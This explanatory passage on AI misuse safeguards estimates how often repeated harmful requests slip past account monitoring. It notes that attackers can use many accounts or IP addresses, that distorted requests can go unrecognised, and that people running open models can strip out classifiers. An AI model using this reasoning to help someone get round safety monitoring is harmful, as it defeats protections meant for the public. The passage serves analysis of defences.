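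p / (p + (1 − p)d) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9%,

where d is the chance that a failed attempt closes the account. Someone with many accounts can keep going, as Plesner's team did with IP addresses. Monitoring also depends partly on the form of a request, because the provider has to recognize a distorted attempt as harmful.

Identity checks are less useful for AI safety than for the problem CAPTCHAs address. CAPTCHAs are mainly meant to establish whether a visitor is a person, but someone who asks a model for harmful help usually is one. Identity checks can still limit the number of accounts and let a company decide who gets access to which model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 is not generally available on the company's chat website.

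All these safeguards require someone to run them. People who download an open model, such as one of the five in Maddula's study, can leave out the classifiers and make as many attempts as their computers allow. The model's own safety training is then the only protection, and it has to work whatever form the request takes.
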